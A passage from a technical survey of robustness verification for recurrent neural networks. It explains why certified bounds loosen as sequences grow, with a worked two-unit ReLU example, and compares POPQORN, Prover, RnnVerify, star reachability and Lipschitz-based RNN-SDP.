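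From 4 frames to 14, the running time grew about sixfold, which is between the 3.5-fold growth in the number of planes and the 10.5-fold growth in the number of step-passes. This is consistent with POPQORN spending much of its time fitting planes. So is the contrast with the vanilla RNNs, which need the same passes back through time but no planes. Ryou and colleagues attribute POPQORN's failure to scale to speech classifiers to the search for planes, which it repeats for every operation in the network.

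## Why the bounds loosen as the sequence grows

For 32-unit networks with $p = \infty$, POPQORN's certified radius on images cut into 14 slices is less than half its radius on images cut into 4. Attacks on the 14-slice networks need slightly larger changes on average, so these networks are not easier to attack, and the smaller radius must come mostly from looser bounds. Error from early time steps carries over into later ones, scaled by the weights and by the slopes of the bounding lines. The pre-activation ranges also widen along the sequence, so each new relaxation adds a larger gap.

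### How error carries over

Take one hidden unit, $h_t = \varphi(w h_{t-1} + x_t)$. Suppose that the verifier has already enclosed $h_{t-1}$ between two linear functions of the input, $L_{t-1}$ below and $U_{t-1}$ above, which are a constant distance $G_{t-1}$ apart. At step $t$ it encloses $\varphi$ between two parallel lines with slope $s_t \ge 0$ and relaxation gap $g_t$. If $w$ is positive, the new bounds are

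$$U_t = s_t(wU_{t-1} + x_t) + c_t + g_t, \qquad L_t = s_t(wL_{t-1} + x_t) + c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the intercept of the lower line. Subtracting one from the other removes $x_t$ and $c_t$. If $w$ is negative, $U_{t-1}$ and $L_{t-1}$ change places, so in general

$$G_t = |w|\,s_t\,G_{t-1} + g_t.$$

The starting state is a constant, so $G_0 = 0$. Substituting the formula into itself gives

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} g_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{t} |w|\,s_j,$$

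with the empty product for $k = t$ equal to 1. Each step contributes its own gap, multiplied by $|w|s_j$ once for every later step. If these factors stay below a number smaller than 1, old gaps fade, and the total levels off as long as the new gaps stay bounded. If the factors stay above a number larger than 1, old gaps grow exponentially. When the two lines are not parallel, the distance between the bounds varies with the input, but the formula still gives an upper limit on it if $s_t$ is the larger slope and $g_t$ the largest gap.

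A real hidden state has many units, so the weight becomes a matrix. Let $c^{(k)}$ now be the row of coefficients that back-substitution places on the hidden state $a^{(k)}$. With parallel lines, the upper and lower linear bounds on the margin are exactly

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{r} |c^{(k)}_r|\,g^{(k)}_r, \qquad c^{(k)} = \left(c^{(k+1)} \odot s^{(k+1)}\right)W^{aa},$$

apart, where $r$ runs over the hidden units. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, derived the corresponding sum for feedforward ReLU networks, where each layer's error passes through the weight matrices and slopes of all the layers after it. In a feedforward network those matrices are all different. An unrolled recurrent network applies the same $W^{aa}$ every time, so if that matrix stretches a particular combination of hidden units, it can do so again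 at every step.

Adding the errors up is also pessimistic. Each unit's bounding line touches its function at certain inputs, where the error is zero, but these inputs differ between units. The sum of the lines may therefore never touch the sum of the functions, and Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached. One of their examples is $x_7$, a sum in the hand-worked DeepPoly network. Back-substitution gave $x_7 \le x_1 + 2$, but $x_7 \le x_1 + 1$ is also true, so the first bound is at least 1 too high everywhere.

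### Two units that always agree

Consider two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, with identical weights. Both follow $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(wh_{t-1} + x_t)$, start at 0 and read the same input, which ranges over $[-1, 1]$ at every step. Their difference $b - a$ is therefore always 0, but a verifier that relaxes each unit separately cannot prove this.

At the first step, the parallel bounds are $0.5x_1 \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) \le 0.5x_1 + 0.5$. Taking the lower line for $b$ and the upper line for $a$ gives

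$$b_1 - a_1 \ge 0.5x_1 - (0.5x_1 + 0.5) = -0.5.$$

No input attains this bound, because the lower line is exact only at $x_1 = 0$ and the upper line only at $x_1 = \pm 1$. Interval arithmetic gives a looser lower bound of $-1$ on the difference between the units, because it uses only the fact that each unit lies in $[0, 1]$. Lower lines with slope 0 or 1, which DeepPoly and CROWN use, also give $-1$, because $x_1$ no longer cancels.

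Now let $w = 1$. At the second step, back-substitution bounds the pre-activation below by $0.5x_1 + x_2$, which is at least $-1.5$, and above by $0.5x_1 + 0.5 + x_2$, which is at most $2$. The slope is $2/3.5 = 4/7$, and the second step adds a gap of $1.5 \times 4/7 = 6/7$. The slope also scales the first step's gap of $1/2$ to $4/7 \times 1/2 = 2/7$. The gaps total $8/7$, so the verifier proves only $b_2 - a_2 \ge -8/7 \approx -1.14$. The table continues the calculation for $w = 1$ and repeats it for $w = 0.5$.

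| $w$ | Step | Pre-activation range | Slope $s_t$ | New gap $g_t$ | Carried gap | Proved bound on $b - a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $[-1, 1]$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | $-0.50$ |
| 1 | 2 | $[-1.5, 2]$ | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.29 | $-1.14$ |
| 1 | 3 | $[-1.86, 3]$ | 0.62 | 1.15 | 0.71 | $-1.85$ |
| 1 | 4 | $[-2.15, 4]$ | 0.65 | 1.40 | 1.21 | $-2.60$ |
| 0.5 | 1 | $[-1, 1]$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | $-0.50$ |
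| 0.5 | 2 | $[-1.25, 1.5]$ | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.14 | $-0.82$ |
| 0.5 | 3 | $[-1.34, 1.75]$ | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.23 | $-0.99$ |
| 0.5 | 4 | $[-1.38, 1.88]$ | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.29 | $-1.08$ |
| 0.5 | limit | $[-1.41, 2]$ | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.34 | $-1.17$ |

For $w = 1$, interval arithmetic gives lower bounds of $-1$, $-2$ and $-3$ after one, two and three steps. Back-substitution gives a tighter bound at each length, but that bound still falls without limit as the sequence grows.

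To turn this into a classification problem, let $a$ and $b$ be the scores of two classes and add an output bias of 1 in favour of $b$. The true margin is then 1 for every input and every length, so no attack can succeed. For $w = 1$, the verifier's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 at one step and $-0.14$ at two, so the proof fails at two steps. For $w = 0.5$, the proof succeeds comfortably at two steps, succeeds at three with a lower bound of less than 0.01, and fails at four. With a bias of 1.2, the $w = 0.5$ network would pass at every length, since the lower bound before adding the bias never falls below $-1.17$.

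### How much comes from wider ranges

With $w = 1$, the actual total gap after three steps is 1.85. If every step had the same slope and gap as the first, 0.5 each, carrying the gaps over would give totals of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after one, two and three steps. The total would approach 1, so a bias of 1 would be enough at any length. The difference between 0.875 and 1.85 comes from the ranges.

Some of that widening is real. With $w = 1$ the units can reach 2 after two steps and 3 after three, so any sound verifier has to allow for these values. But the lower ends of the ranges are mostly artefacts. A ReLU output is never negative, so the true pre-activation never falls below $-1$, yet the parallel lower lines give a lower bound of $-2.15$ by step 4. A verifier could correct this with little extra computation by also using $h_{t-1} \ge 0$. With the true ranges, the total gap is exactly half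 the upper end of the range. For $w = 1$ that gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which still grows by 0.5 at each step, and the proof still fails at two steps. For $w = 0.5$ it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which always stays below 1, so the proof for the same network with a bias of 1 succeeds at every length. Tighter ranges can therefore make a proof succeed, but even exact ranges don't stop the gap growing when the state can keep growing.

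Ryou and colleagues also point out that DeepPoly's precision on a nonlinear operation depends on how tight its input intervals are. How strongly it depends on them varies with the operation:

- For ReLU on $[-r, r]$, parallel lines have a gap of $r/2$, so doubling the range doubles the gap.
- Tanh is almost straight near zero. On a narrow range $[-r, r]$, CROWN's lines have a gap of about $r^3/6$, so doubling the range multiplies the gap by about eight. On very wide ranges the gap levels off towards 2.
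- For a product of two variables whose ranges have widths $P$ and $Z$, the best pair of bounding planes has an average gap of $PZ/2$. Doubling both ranges quadruples it.

These rates matter for LSTMs because one of the two widths in the forget-gate product is the width of the previous cell state's range, which can keep growing for as long as the forget gate stays open. An LSTM adds a number between $-1$ and $1$ to its cell state at each step, whereas the hidden state of a tanh RNN always lies in $[-1, 1]$.

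### Why early gaps do more harm than their share

The unfolded sum understates the effect of early steps in the example. Of the 1.85 after three steps with $w = 1$, step 3 contributes 1.15, step 2 contributes 0.53 and step 1 only 0.18. But the gap at step 1 also widens the ranges at steps 2 and 3, and the sum includes the resulting error in the terms for those steps.

Splitting the input range shows how much the relaxation at step 1 loosens the final bounds. If $x_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$, the first ReLU returns $x_1$ and needs no relaxation, and the total gap after three steps is 1.5. If $x_1$ lies in $[-1, 0]$, the first ReLU returns 0 and the total gap is 1.14. Even the larger of these gaps is 0.35 smaller than the gap without splitting, a reduction about twice the amount attributed to step 1 in the sum. Lin and Hong give the same reason for refining early units first, though in their experiments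 refinement recovers fewer inputs as sequences lengthen, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the accumulated error.

Zelazny and colleagues found evidence in feedforward networks that the first relaxation matters this much. They built a verifier, MiniMIP, that evaluates the first layer of ReLUs exactly in each back-substitution and relaxes the others as usual. It uses a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers. On four digit classifiers with five or eight hidden layers, MiniMIP proved robustness in 2,378 cases, compared with 1,087 for the same verifier without the exact first layer, which is an implementation of α-CROWN. MiniMIP was about 5.6 times slower.

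### Why one unit is not enough to see it

The example needs two units because the loss does not appear with one. In the chain $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(wh_{t-1} + x_t)$ with positive $w$, raising an input never lowers the final state, so the final state is largest when every input is 1 and smallest when every input is $-1$. Interval arithmetic evaluates these two cases, so its bounds are exact however long the chain is. The upper bound from back-substitution is also exact, which is why the one-unit network used earlier to introduce POPQORN reached its bound of 2.

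The linear bounds on a single unit move apart, as the formula for $G_t$ requires. The final numerical bound may not loosen, however, because the upper line can still touch the function at the input where the function is largest. A margin is the difference between two scores that depend on the same frames. Inputs that make one score large usually affect the other too. The verifier must track this dependence through every step to benefit from it, but each relaxation loses some of it.

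### Certified and attack radii at 4, 7 and 14 steps

In the two-unit network everything scales with the size of the perturbation. With $w = 1$ and a bias of 1, the certified radius is therefore 2 at one step, 0.875 at two and 0.54 at three, while the true radius is unlimited. On trained networks nobody knows the true radius, but attacks limit it from above. The sliced-digit experiment by Ko and colleagues provides both numbers at three lengths. These are their averages for 32 hidden units and $p = \infty$, with the ratio of the attack to the certified radius added:

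| Network | Time steps | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| Vanilla RNN | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

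All six networks classify the same kind of image, and with $p = \infty$ the set of allowed changes to an image does not depend on the number of slices $m$, so the radii can be compared directly. With $p = 2$ the set does depend on $m$, and each radius must first be multiplied by $\sqrt{m}$ to get the total change allowed. The average attack size on the vanilla RNN drops from 1.38 at 4 slices to 0.76 at 14 before this correction, but is 2.75 and 2.84 after it, so the drop does not show that the longer network is more fragile. The certified radius still shrinks after the correction, from 0.41 to 0.18.

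The ratio may overstate how loose the bounds are, because attacks may miss the smallest harmful change. They might miss it by more on longer sequences, where gradients have to pass back through more steps. The CLEVER estimate is a partial check on this, because it doesn't search for an adversarial input, but it also relies on gradients. It does not fall with length either. Between 4 and 14 steps, the ratio of the CLEVER estimate to the vanilla RNN's certified radius grows by a factor of 2.6, the same as the attack's ratio.

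A 3.5-fold increase in length thus makes the certificates about 2.6 times looser for vanilla RNNs and 2.5 times looser for LSTMs. This is slower than the exponential growth the formula allows, but the certified radius understates how much the bounds loosen at a fixed $\varepsilon$. The binary search lowers $\varepsilon$ until the proof succeeds, and a lower $\varepsilon$ narrows every range and tightens every relaxation.

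Ryou and colleagues measured the effect of sequence length with their verifier, Prover, on LSTMs with one layer and 32 hidden units. They allowed changes of up to 0.01 to every pixel in all frames, and tested the first 100 images that each network classified correctly. When the number of frames rose from 4 to 7, the share of images proved robust fell from 89% to 56% with the LP version of Prover, which fits the bounding planes by linear programming, and from 91% to 63% with the OPT version, which also tunes the planes to the property being verified. They conclude that precision loss accumulates along the frames and that, of the model dimensions they varied, the number of frames affects precision most.

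Their table has no attacks, so the 7-frame network could actually be less robust, but this is unlikely to explain much of the drop. The two networks have almost the same test accuracy, 96.1% and 96.5%. For LSTMs of the same size and length, the attacks that Ko and colleagues found averaged about 0.26, which is 26 times the perturbation that Prover failed to certify for over a third of the images. However, those networks were trained separately, and an average is weak evidence about the most fragile inputs.

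Tighter planes increase the share of cases a verifier can prove at each sequence length, but that share still falls as the sequence grows. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran three verifiers with $\varepsilon = 0.012$ in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*. Going from 4 to 7 frames cut the share proved from 83% to 53% for the tightest verifier and from 40% to 7% for the loosest.

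### Are early frames really more sensitive?

The same accumulation should make the certified radius depend on which part of the sequence changes. Ryou and colleagues tested this on ten images, using an LSTM that reads each image as 7 slices. They let one slice change at a time and searched for its certified radius with POPQORN and both versions of Prover. All three methods certified smaller changes to early slices than to late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to approximation error, which builds up over more steps when the changed slice comes early.

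Ko and colleagues, by contrast, interpreted the similar trend in their pen strokes as real sensitivity. *Cert-RNN*, a later verifier, also treats small certified radii as a property of the network. It concludes that words with smaller radii tend to matter more for the prediction, and that LSTMs with fewer layers are more robust. Whether "layers" means time steps or stacked LSTMs, more of them also means more relaxations between the input and the scores.

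The two-unit network shows that looseness alone can produce the trend. Suppose it runs for three steps with $w = 1$ and a bias of 1, and only one input varies around 0 while the other two stay at 0. The certified radius is 1.33 for the first input, 1.5 for the second and 2 for the third, even though none of the three can change the prediction. Someone who used these radii to measure sensitivity would wrongly rank the first input as the most dangerous.

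The pen-stroke explanation could still be right, because image slices are not displacements and the two experiments' results could have different causes. Attacks on single frames could help distinguish greater sensitivity in early frames from loose bounds, provided they use the same network, input and norm as the certificate. If early frames are more sensitive, the smallest successful attack should shrink towards the start of the sequence along with the certified radius. If the attack size stays flat or rises while the certified radius shrinks, loose bounds are the better explanation.

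This test could mislead if the attack is weak. A gradient-based attack may do poorly on early frames because, as in training, the gradient can fade as it passes back through the steps. Its failures would then be mistaken for loose bounds. On a small ReLU network with a few frames, a complete verifier could instead compute the true radius of each frame. The ratio of certified to true radius would then measure looseness at each position directly, and the true radius alone would show which frames the prediction depends on.

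## From 2019: exact encodings, invariants and Lipschitz bounds as alternatives

A complete verifier for recurrent networks has existed since 2019, when Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, unrolled a ReLU network and encoded every ReLU exactly, so no relaxation error accumulates. In the worst case, though, each extra ReLU doubles the solver's work. Later methods avoid the unrolled network by proving one bound that holds at every time step, or by carrying sets of hidden states from one time step to the next. Another approach bounds how fast the output can change with the input. All the experiments below use vanilla RNNs.

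### Exact encoding of the unrolled network

The encoding is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), the kind of problem that MiniMIP solves for its first layer of ReLUs. Take $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ with $l \le v \le u$ and $l < 0 < u$. One binary variable $\delta$ describes it exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le u\delta, \qquad y \le v - l(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $\delta = 1$ the constraints force $y = v$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $y = 0$. If $\delta$ could take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it would leave $y \le u(v-l)/(u-l)$, the upper line of the linear relaxation. Requiring $\delta$ to be 0 or 1 therefore makes the encoding exact but slow to solve.

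The exact encoding proves $b - a = 0$ at every length for the two identical units $a$ and $b$ on which back-substitution failed. It needs two binary variables per time step, so a four-step proof has up to $2^8$ combinations to rule out, although a solver can usually discard most of them in groups.

Akintunde and colleagues studied agents rather than classifiers. Their recurrent network has 16 hidden units and balances a simulated pendulum by pushing it left or right. At each step the agent reads all its observations so far, so the program contains one unrolling of length 1, another of length 2, and so on. Their tool, RNSVerify, checked whether the pendulum could fall more than a given angle to the left within one to eight steps. It is sound and complete for runs of a fixed length, given linear constraints for the environment. When a property fails, it returns a run that violates it. In one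 such run, three steps long, the agent pushed the pendulum in the direction it was already falling.

The layout of the unrolled network affects both the size of the program and the time needed to solve it. One version multiplies every frame by the input matrix in the first layer and carries the results, 16 numbers per frame, up to the layers that need them. The other carries the raw frames, at two numbers per frame. At eight steps, the first version has 11,130 variables and the second has 4,970. For the largest of the four angles tested, the solver took 693 seconds on the first and 0.7 seconds on the second. At seven steps, the times were 54 and 32 seconds, so the size of the program does not reliably predict solving time.

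### An invariant in place of the copies

Programmers have long proved facts about loops without running them, by finding a statement that is true at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, applied this idea to the hidden state. For a candidate bound $I(h, t)$ on the hidden state $h$ after step $t$, a proof has three parts:

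1. The starting state satisfies $I(h_0, 0)$.
2. If $h_{t-1}$ satisfies $I(h_{t-1}, t-1)$ and $x_t$ is any allowed frame, the next state satisfies $I(h_t, t)$.
3. No state that satisfies the bound, together with an allowed frame, produces a forbidden output.

The first two make $I$ an inductive invariant. The last two concern a single copy of the cell, which Jacoby and colleagues call the snapshot network. This network takes the old hidden state as an ordinary input and has one extra input for $t$, so its size does not depend on the sequence length. Marabou, an existing verifier for feedforward networks, checks both.

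Their running example has one hidden unit, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, which starts at 0 and reads five frames in $[-3, 3]$. Can its output reach 16? Take the candidate $h_t \le 3t$. It holds at the start, because $h_0 = 0$. If $h_{t-1} \le 3(t-1)$, then

$$h_t \le \mathrm{ReLU}(3(t-1) + 3) = 3t,$$

so every step preserves it. At step 5 the output is at most 15, which completes the proof.

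To find such a bound automatically, Jacoby and colleagues restrict the search to the form $\alpha_l t \le h_t \le \alpha_u t$. For one unit, they use binary search. If a candidate fails the induction check, it is too tight, and they raise $\alpha_u$. If it passes but doesn't prove the output property, it is too loose, and they lower $\alpha_u$. In the example, the induction check requires $\alpha_u \ge 3$, and the output bound $4\alpha_u + 3$ is below 16 only if $\alpha_u < 3.25$. Starting from the range $[-10, 10]$, the search tries 0, 5, 2.5, 3.75 and then 3.125, which satisfies both conditions.

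When a layer has several units, each unit's bound depends on the others, and loosening one slope can break another unit's induction check. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a MILP to search for all of a layer's slopes together, minimizing the total distance between upper and lower slopes. The MILP encodes every time step, but only for one layer. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool searches for tighter ones and tries the proof again.

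### What a linear invariant loses

A bound can be true and still fail the induction check. Jacoby and colleagues extend their example with a second recurrent unit, $g_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{t-1} + h_t)$, and propose $g_t \le 9t$ as its invariant for five steps. This holds, since $g$ is at most 3, 9, 18, 30 and 45 at those steps. But at step 4 the induction check uses only $g_3 \le 27$ and $h_4 \le 12$, which allow $g_4 = 39$, above the invariant's limit of 36. The smallest slope that passes the check is 15, which gives an output bound of 75, too loose to prove that the output stays below 60, as intended.

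The form $\alpha t$ also gives loose bounds for some networks. Suppose the two identical units have recurrent weight $w = 0.5$ and read inputs in $[-1, 1]$. Neither unit ever reaches 2, but the smallest slope that passes induction is 1, so the bound after 20 steps is 20. At four steps the method proves only $b - a \ge -1.5$, whereas back-substitution gave $-1.08$. For $w = 1$ it proves lower bounds on $b - a$ of 0, $-1$, $-2$ and $-3$ at one to four steps, which beats back-substitution only at one and two steps. The snapshot network treats the final step exactly, which helps on very short sequences, but before that step the invariant bounds each unit separately and does not use the fact that they are equal.

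For $w = 0.5$, the constant bound $0 \le h_t \le 2$ does much better. It holds by induction, because $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$, and it gives $b - a \ge -1$ at every step. With an output bias of 1.2 in favour of $b$, a single check then proves robustness for sequences of any length, whereas back-substitution would need a new proof for each length.

Other researchers have worked on proofs that hold for any number of time steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio) improved the MILP approach for ReLU agents and added a sound algorithm for unbounded time. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extended this to linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang, Shinn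 and colleagues, 2020) combined invariants with polytopes, which can keep relations between units that are lost when each unit is bounded separately.

### Speed and proofs on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested their tool, RnnVerify, on six speaker-recognition networks. Each has one or two recurrent layers of two to eight units, followed by five non-recurrent layers. The inputs were 25 random vectors, not real recordings, and each vector was repeated at every time step. Each entry could change by up to 0.01 at every step, and the tool had to show that the runner-up class could not outscore the top class.

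On a smaller network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds for a sequence of 180 frames, while RNSVerify hit a 24-hour limit. RnnVerify's running time can still grow with sequence length, because its search for slopes also depends on length. For a network with one recurrent layer of two units, the average time rose from 4 seconds at 3 frames to 9 seconds at 20. With four units in that layer, it rose from 17 seconds to 264 over the same range. Marabou's induction checks took 85% of the total running time.

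RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 cases. It proved all 150 cases with two frames but only 87 of 150 with 20. For the network with one layer of eight units, it proved all 25 cases with two frames but only 2 with four. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the losses to bounds that keep rising with $t$ while the real hidden states usually do not. Invariants therefore avoid most of the extra computation that long sequences require, but linear invariants still become looser as sequences get longer.

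### Star sets

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, carry the set of possible hidden states forward instead. A star set has the form

$$\{\,c + \beta_1 v_1 + \dots + \beta_r v_r \;:\; C\beta \le d\,\},$$

with a centre $c$, fixed vectors $v_i$ and variables $\beta_i$. It resembles a zonotope, but linear constraints can tie the variables together. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only $c$ and the $v_i$. The new frame varies independently of everything before it, so the verifier adds its star to the star of the old hidden state by listing both sets of variables side by side. This step is exact.

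At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the exact method splits the star in two. One part gets the constraint $v \ge 0$ and is otherwise unchanged, while the other gets $v < 0$ and the verifier sets that unit to zero. After $T$ steps with $n$ hidden units and $p$ outputs, there can be $2^{Tn+p}$ stars. Each star keeps the variables of the original frames, so if some of its outputs are misclassified, the verifier can recover every input sequence that causes them.

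The actual number of stars depends heavily on the input. For one of the 25 speaker inputs, Tran and colleagues counted 3 stars at 5 frames, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20. The proof attempt at 20 frames took over six minutes. Several other inputs needed only one star at every length and took about a hundredth of a second. On average, the exact method was about ten times faster than RNSVerify at 20 frames.

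To avoid the splitting, Tran and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that replaces each uncertain ReLU with a new variable inside the triangle formed by the usual upper line and the two lower lines of slope 0 and 1. A star keeps both lower lines, while DeepPoly and CROWN use only one. On the two identical units with $w = 1$, this gives $b - a \ge -0.5$, $-1$, $-1.5$ and $-2$ after one, two, three and four steps. These bounds are tighter than those from back-substitution with parallel lines, but they still fall by 0.5 at every step. With $w = 0.5$, they never fall below $-1$.

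The verifier can compute the pre-activation ranges for these triangles by linear programming or estimate them faster from the ranges of the variables alone. These are the numbers of cases proved, added up over the six networks, out of 150 at each length:

| Frames | RnnVerify | Relaxed stars, linear programming | Relaxed stars, estimated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 141 | 118 |
| 10 | 90 | 132 | 96 |
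| 15 | 88 | 121 | 95 |
| 20 | 87 | 113 | 89 |

Relaxed stars with linear programming prove the most cases, but their lead shrinks after 10 frames. Half of the decline in proven cases comes from one network with two recurrent layers of two units each, where the number falls from 23 to 9. Running time can also rise steeply, because every frame and every uncertain ReLU adds variables. On the network with two layers of four units, the average time grew from 0.07 seconds at 5 frames to 509 seconds at 20. With estimated ranges instead of linear programming, it stayed below half a second.

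### Conflicting results on the small network

RnnVerify reported that the small network was robust for all 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20. Tran and colleagues used exact stars and found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at length 20. When they raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported all 25 inputs as robust.

Part of the conflict may arise because Jacoby and colleagues checked only the runner-up class, while Tran and colleagues counted any change of label. RNSVerify, which is complete, had also found no counterexample to the original queries. The result at a hundred times the perturbation is harder to explain this way, and it points to a fault in RnnVerify or in how it encodes the queries. The induction argument itself is sound. Running the 12 counterexamples through the original network and comparing the winner's score with the runner-up's would show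 which explanation is right. Until that is done, RnnVerify's counts are weak evidence of how many cases can be proved with linear invariants.

### Fewer splits with binary symbols

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to avoid a growing list of stars. A hybrid zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope with noise symbols that can only be $-1$ or $1$ and linear equations that link the symbols. Each uncertain ReLU adds one binary symbol, four ordinary ones and three equations, so a single exact set grows in proportion to the number of such ReLUs. The hard step comes at the end, because finding the largest output in the set requires solving a MILP.

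A user can cap the number of binary symbols. The method ranks the uncertain ReLUs from all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles, $-lu/2$, encodes those with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest. Raising the cap never makes the set larger, and a high enough cap makes it exact. The ranking is a heuristic because the area does not account for how an early ReLU with a small triangle may loosen many later ranges.

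The method is designed for control systems whose output becomes the next input. It can also work backwards from a set of unsafe states to find every starting state that leads to them. Zhang and Xu demonstrate the cap on a network with ten hidden units over five steps.

### One Lipschitz constant for all inputs

If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output moves by at most $L$ times the distance its input moves. If $L$ is such a constant for the margin in Euclidean distance, and the margin at $X_0$ is $M$, no total change smaller than $M/L$ can flip the prediction to that rival class. When each of the $m$ frames can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the total change is at most $\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon$, so the network is robust for any $\varepsilon < M/(L\sqrt{m})$.

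Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute an upper bound on $L$ with a method called RNN-SDP. They still unroll the network. What they relax is each activation function's response to a change in its input. The slope of tanh or ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so if the pre-activation changes by $\Delta v$ and the output by $\Delta a$,

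$$\Delta a\,(\Delta v - \Delta a) \ge 0.$$

The method forgets everything else about the activation function. It then looks for the smallest $\rho$, and a weight $\lambda_r \ge 0$ for each unit at each step, such that

$$\|\Delta y\|_2^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2 + \sum_r \lambda_r\,\Delta a_r(\Delta v_r - \Delta a_r) \le 0$$

for all possible changes in the frames and hidden states. Here $\Delta x$ collects the changes to all frames and to the starting state, and $\Delta y$ is the change in the output. For the real network every term in the sum is at least 0, so the first two terms together cannot be positive, and $L = \sqrt{\rho}$ is a valid constant. Finding $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraint says that a matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix gets larger with every frame. Any activation function with known slope limits fits, including sigmoid, whose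 slope is at most $1/4$.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested 100 tanh networks that predict water levels in a system of three tanks. They compared their bound with the largest sensitivity gradient search could find. The bound was less than 1% higher for a single frame and levelled off at about 30% higher for long sequences of up to 100 frames. By comparison, POPQORN's certified radius at 14 frames was about a thirty-fifth of the attack size.

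The two results measure different things, though. The 30% is relative to the worst sensitivity anywhere in the input space, which can be much greater than the sensitivity around a given input. The tank networks were also easier to bound over long sequences because their training pushed the recurrent matrix not to stretch any vector. With slopes of at most 1, old errors then fade instead of growing. No experiment yet compares RNN-SDP with bound propagation on the same classifier.

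Bound propagation can use the region around one input. A tanh unit whose pre-activation stays above 2 has a slope below 0.08, but RNN-SDP still uses the global limit of 1. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried narrower slope limits based on inputs in $[-1, 1]$, which lowered the constants by only 1.1% on average. That range covers all normal inputs, so the result is weak evidence about small balls around one input, where slopes vary less.

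The relaxation does not keep the two identical units equal. Its slope limits allow $a$ to copy its pre-activation at every step while $b$ ignores its own. For $w = 1$, the constant for $b - a$ is then at least $\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. Inputs in $[-1, 1]$ can be $\sqrt{t}$ away from 0, so the method cannot prove anything better than $b - a \ge -t$, which is what interval arithmetic gives. Its advantage is that a user can compute the constants once for a given length and then certify any number of inputs by evaluating their margins, whereas bound propagation starts again for each input and each $\varepsilon$.

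### The obstacle of LSTM gates

Exact encodings and exact stars rely on ReLU being made of two straight pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, and the graph of $\sigma(v)z$ is a curved surface, so no finite set of linear pieces describes an LSTM exactly. Zhang and Xu note that hybrid zonotopes can approximate other activation functions, but the encoding is then no longer exact. Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs and GRUs for future work, as did Tran and colleagues.

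The slope of $\sigma(v)z$ in the direction of $v$ can be as large as $|z|/4$, so RNN-SDP would need a bound on the cell state to set slope limits for the forget-gate product.

An invariant can supply a bound on the cell state. If the cell state starts at 0, each of its entries satisfies $|c_t| \le t$ in every LSTM, because the forget gate never enlarges the old value and the new term lies between $-1$ and 1. This is the kind of linear invariant that RnnVerify looks for, and it needs no search, but it is too loose for most robustness proofs. To check a tighter invariant, a verifier would again have to bound the gate products, but only for a single copy of the cell.

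## 2020 to 2021: Prover fits planes by linear programming and tunes them to the property

POPQORN's search for planes is slow because it has to fit each plane and keep it valid at the same time. Prover, which Ryou and colleagues released in 2020 and published in final form in 2021, does these steps separately. It fits a plane to a finite sample of points, then moves the plane up or down by exactly the amount needed to make it valid. The LP version of Prover uses these planes as they are. The OPT version computes several planes for each product and tunes a mixture of them to the margin. Both versions use DeepPoly's back-substitution.

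### Sample, fit, shift

Suppose that back-substitution has placed the two inputs of $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ in a rectangle $R = [l_v, u_v] \times [l_z, u_z]$. The best lower plane is the one that leaves the least volume between itself and the surface:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta,\kappa} \int_R \big(\sigma(v)\tanh(z) - (\alpha v + \beta z + \kappa)\big)\,dv\,dz \quad \text{such that} \quad \alpha v + \beta z + \kappa \le \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \text{ on all of } R.$$

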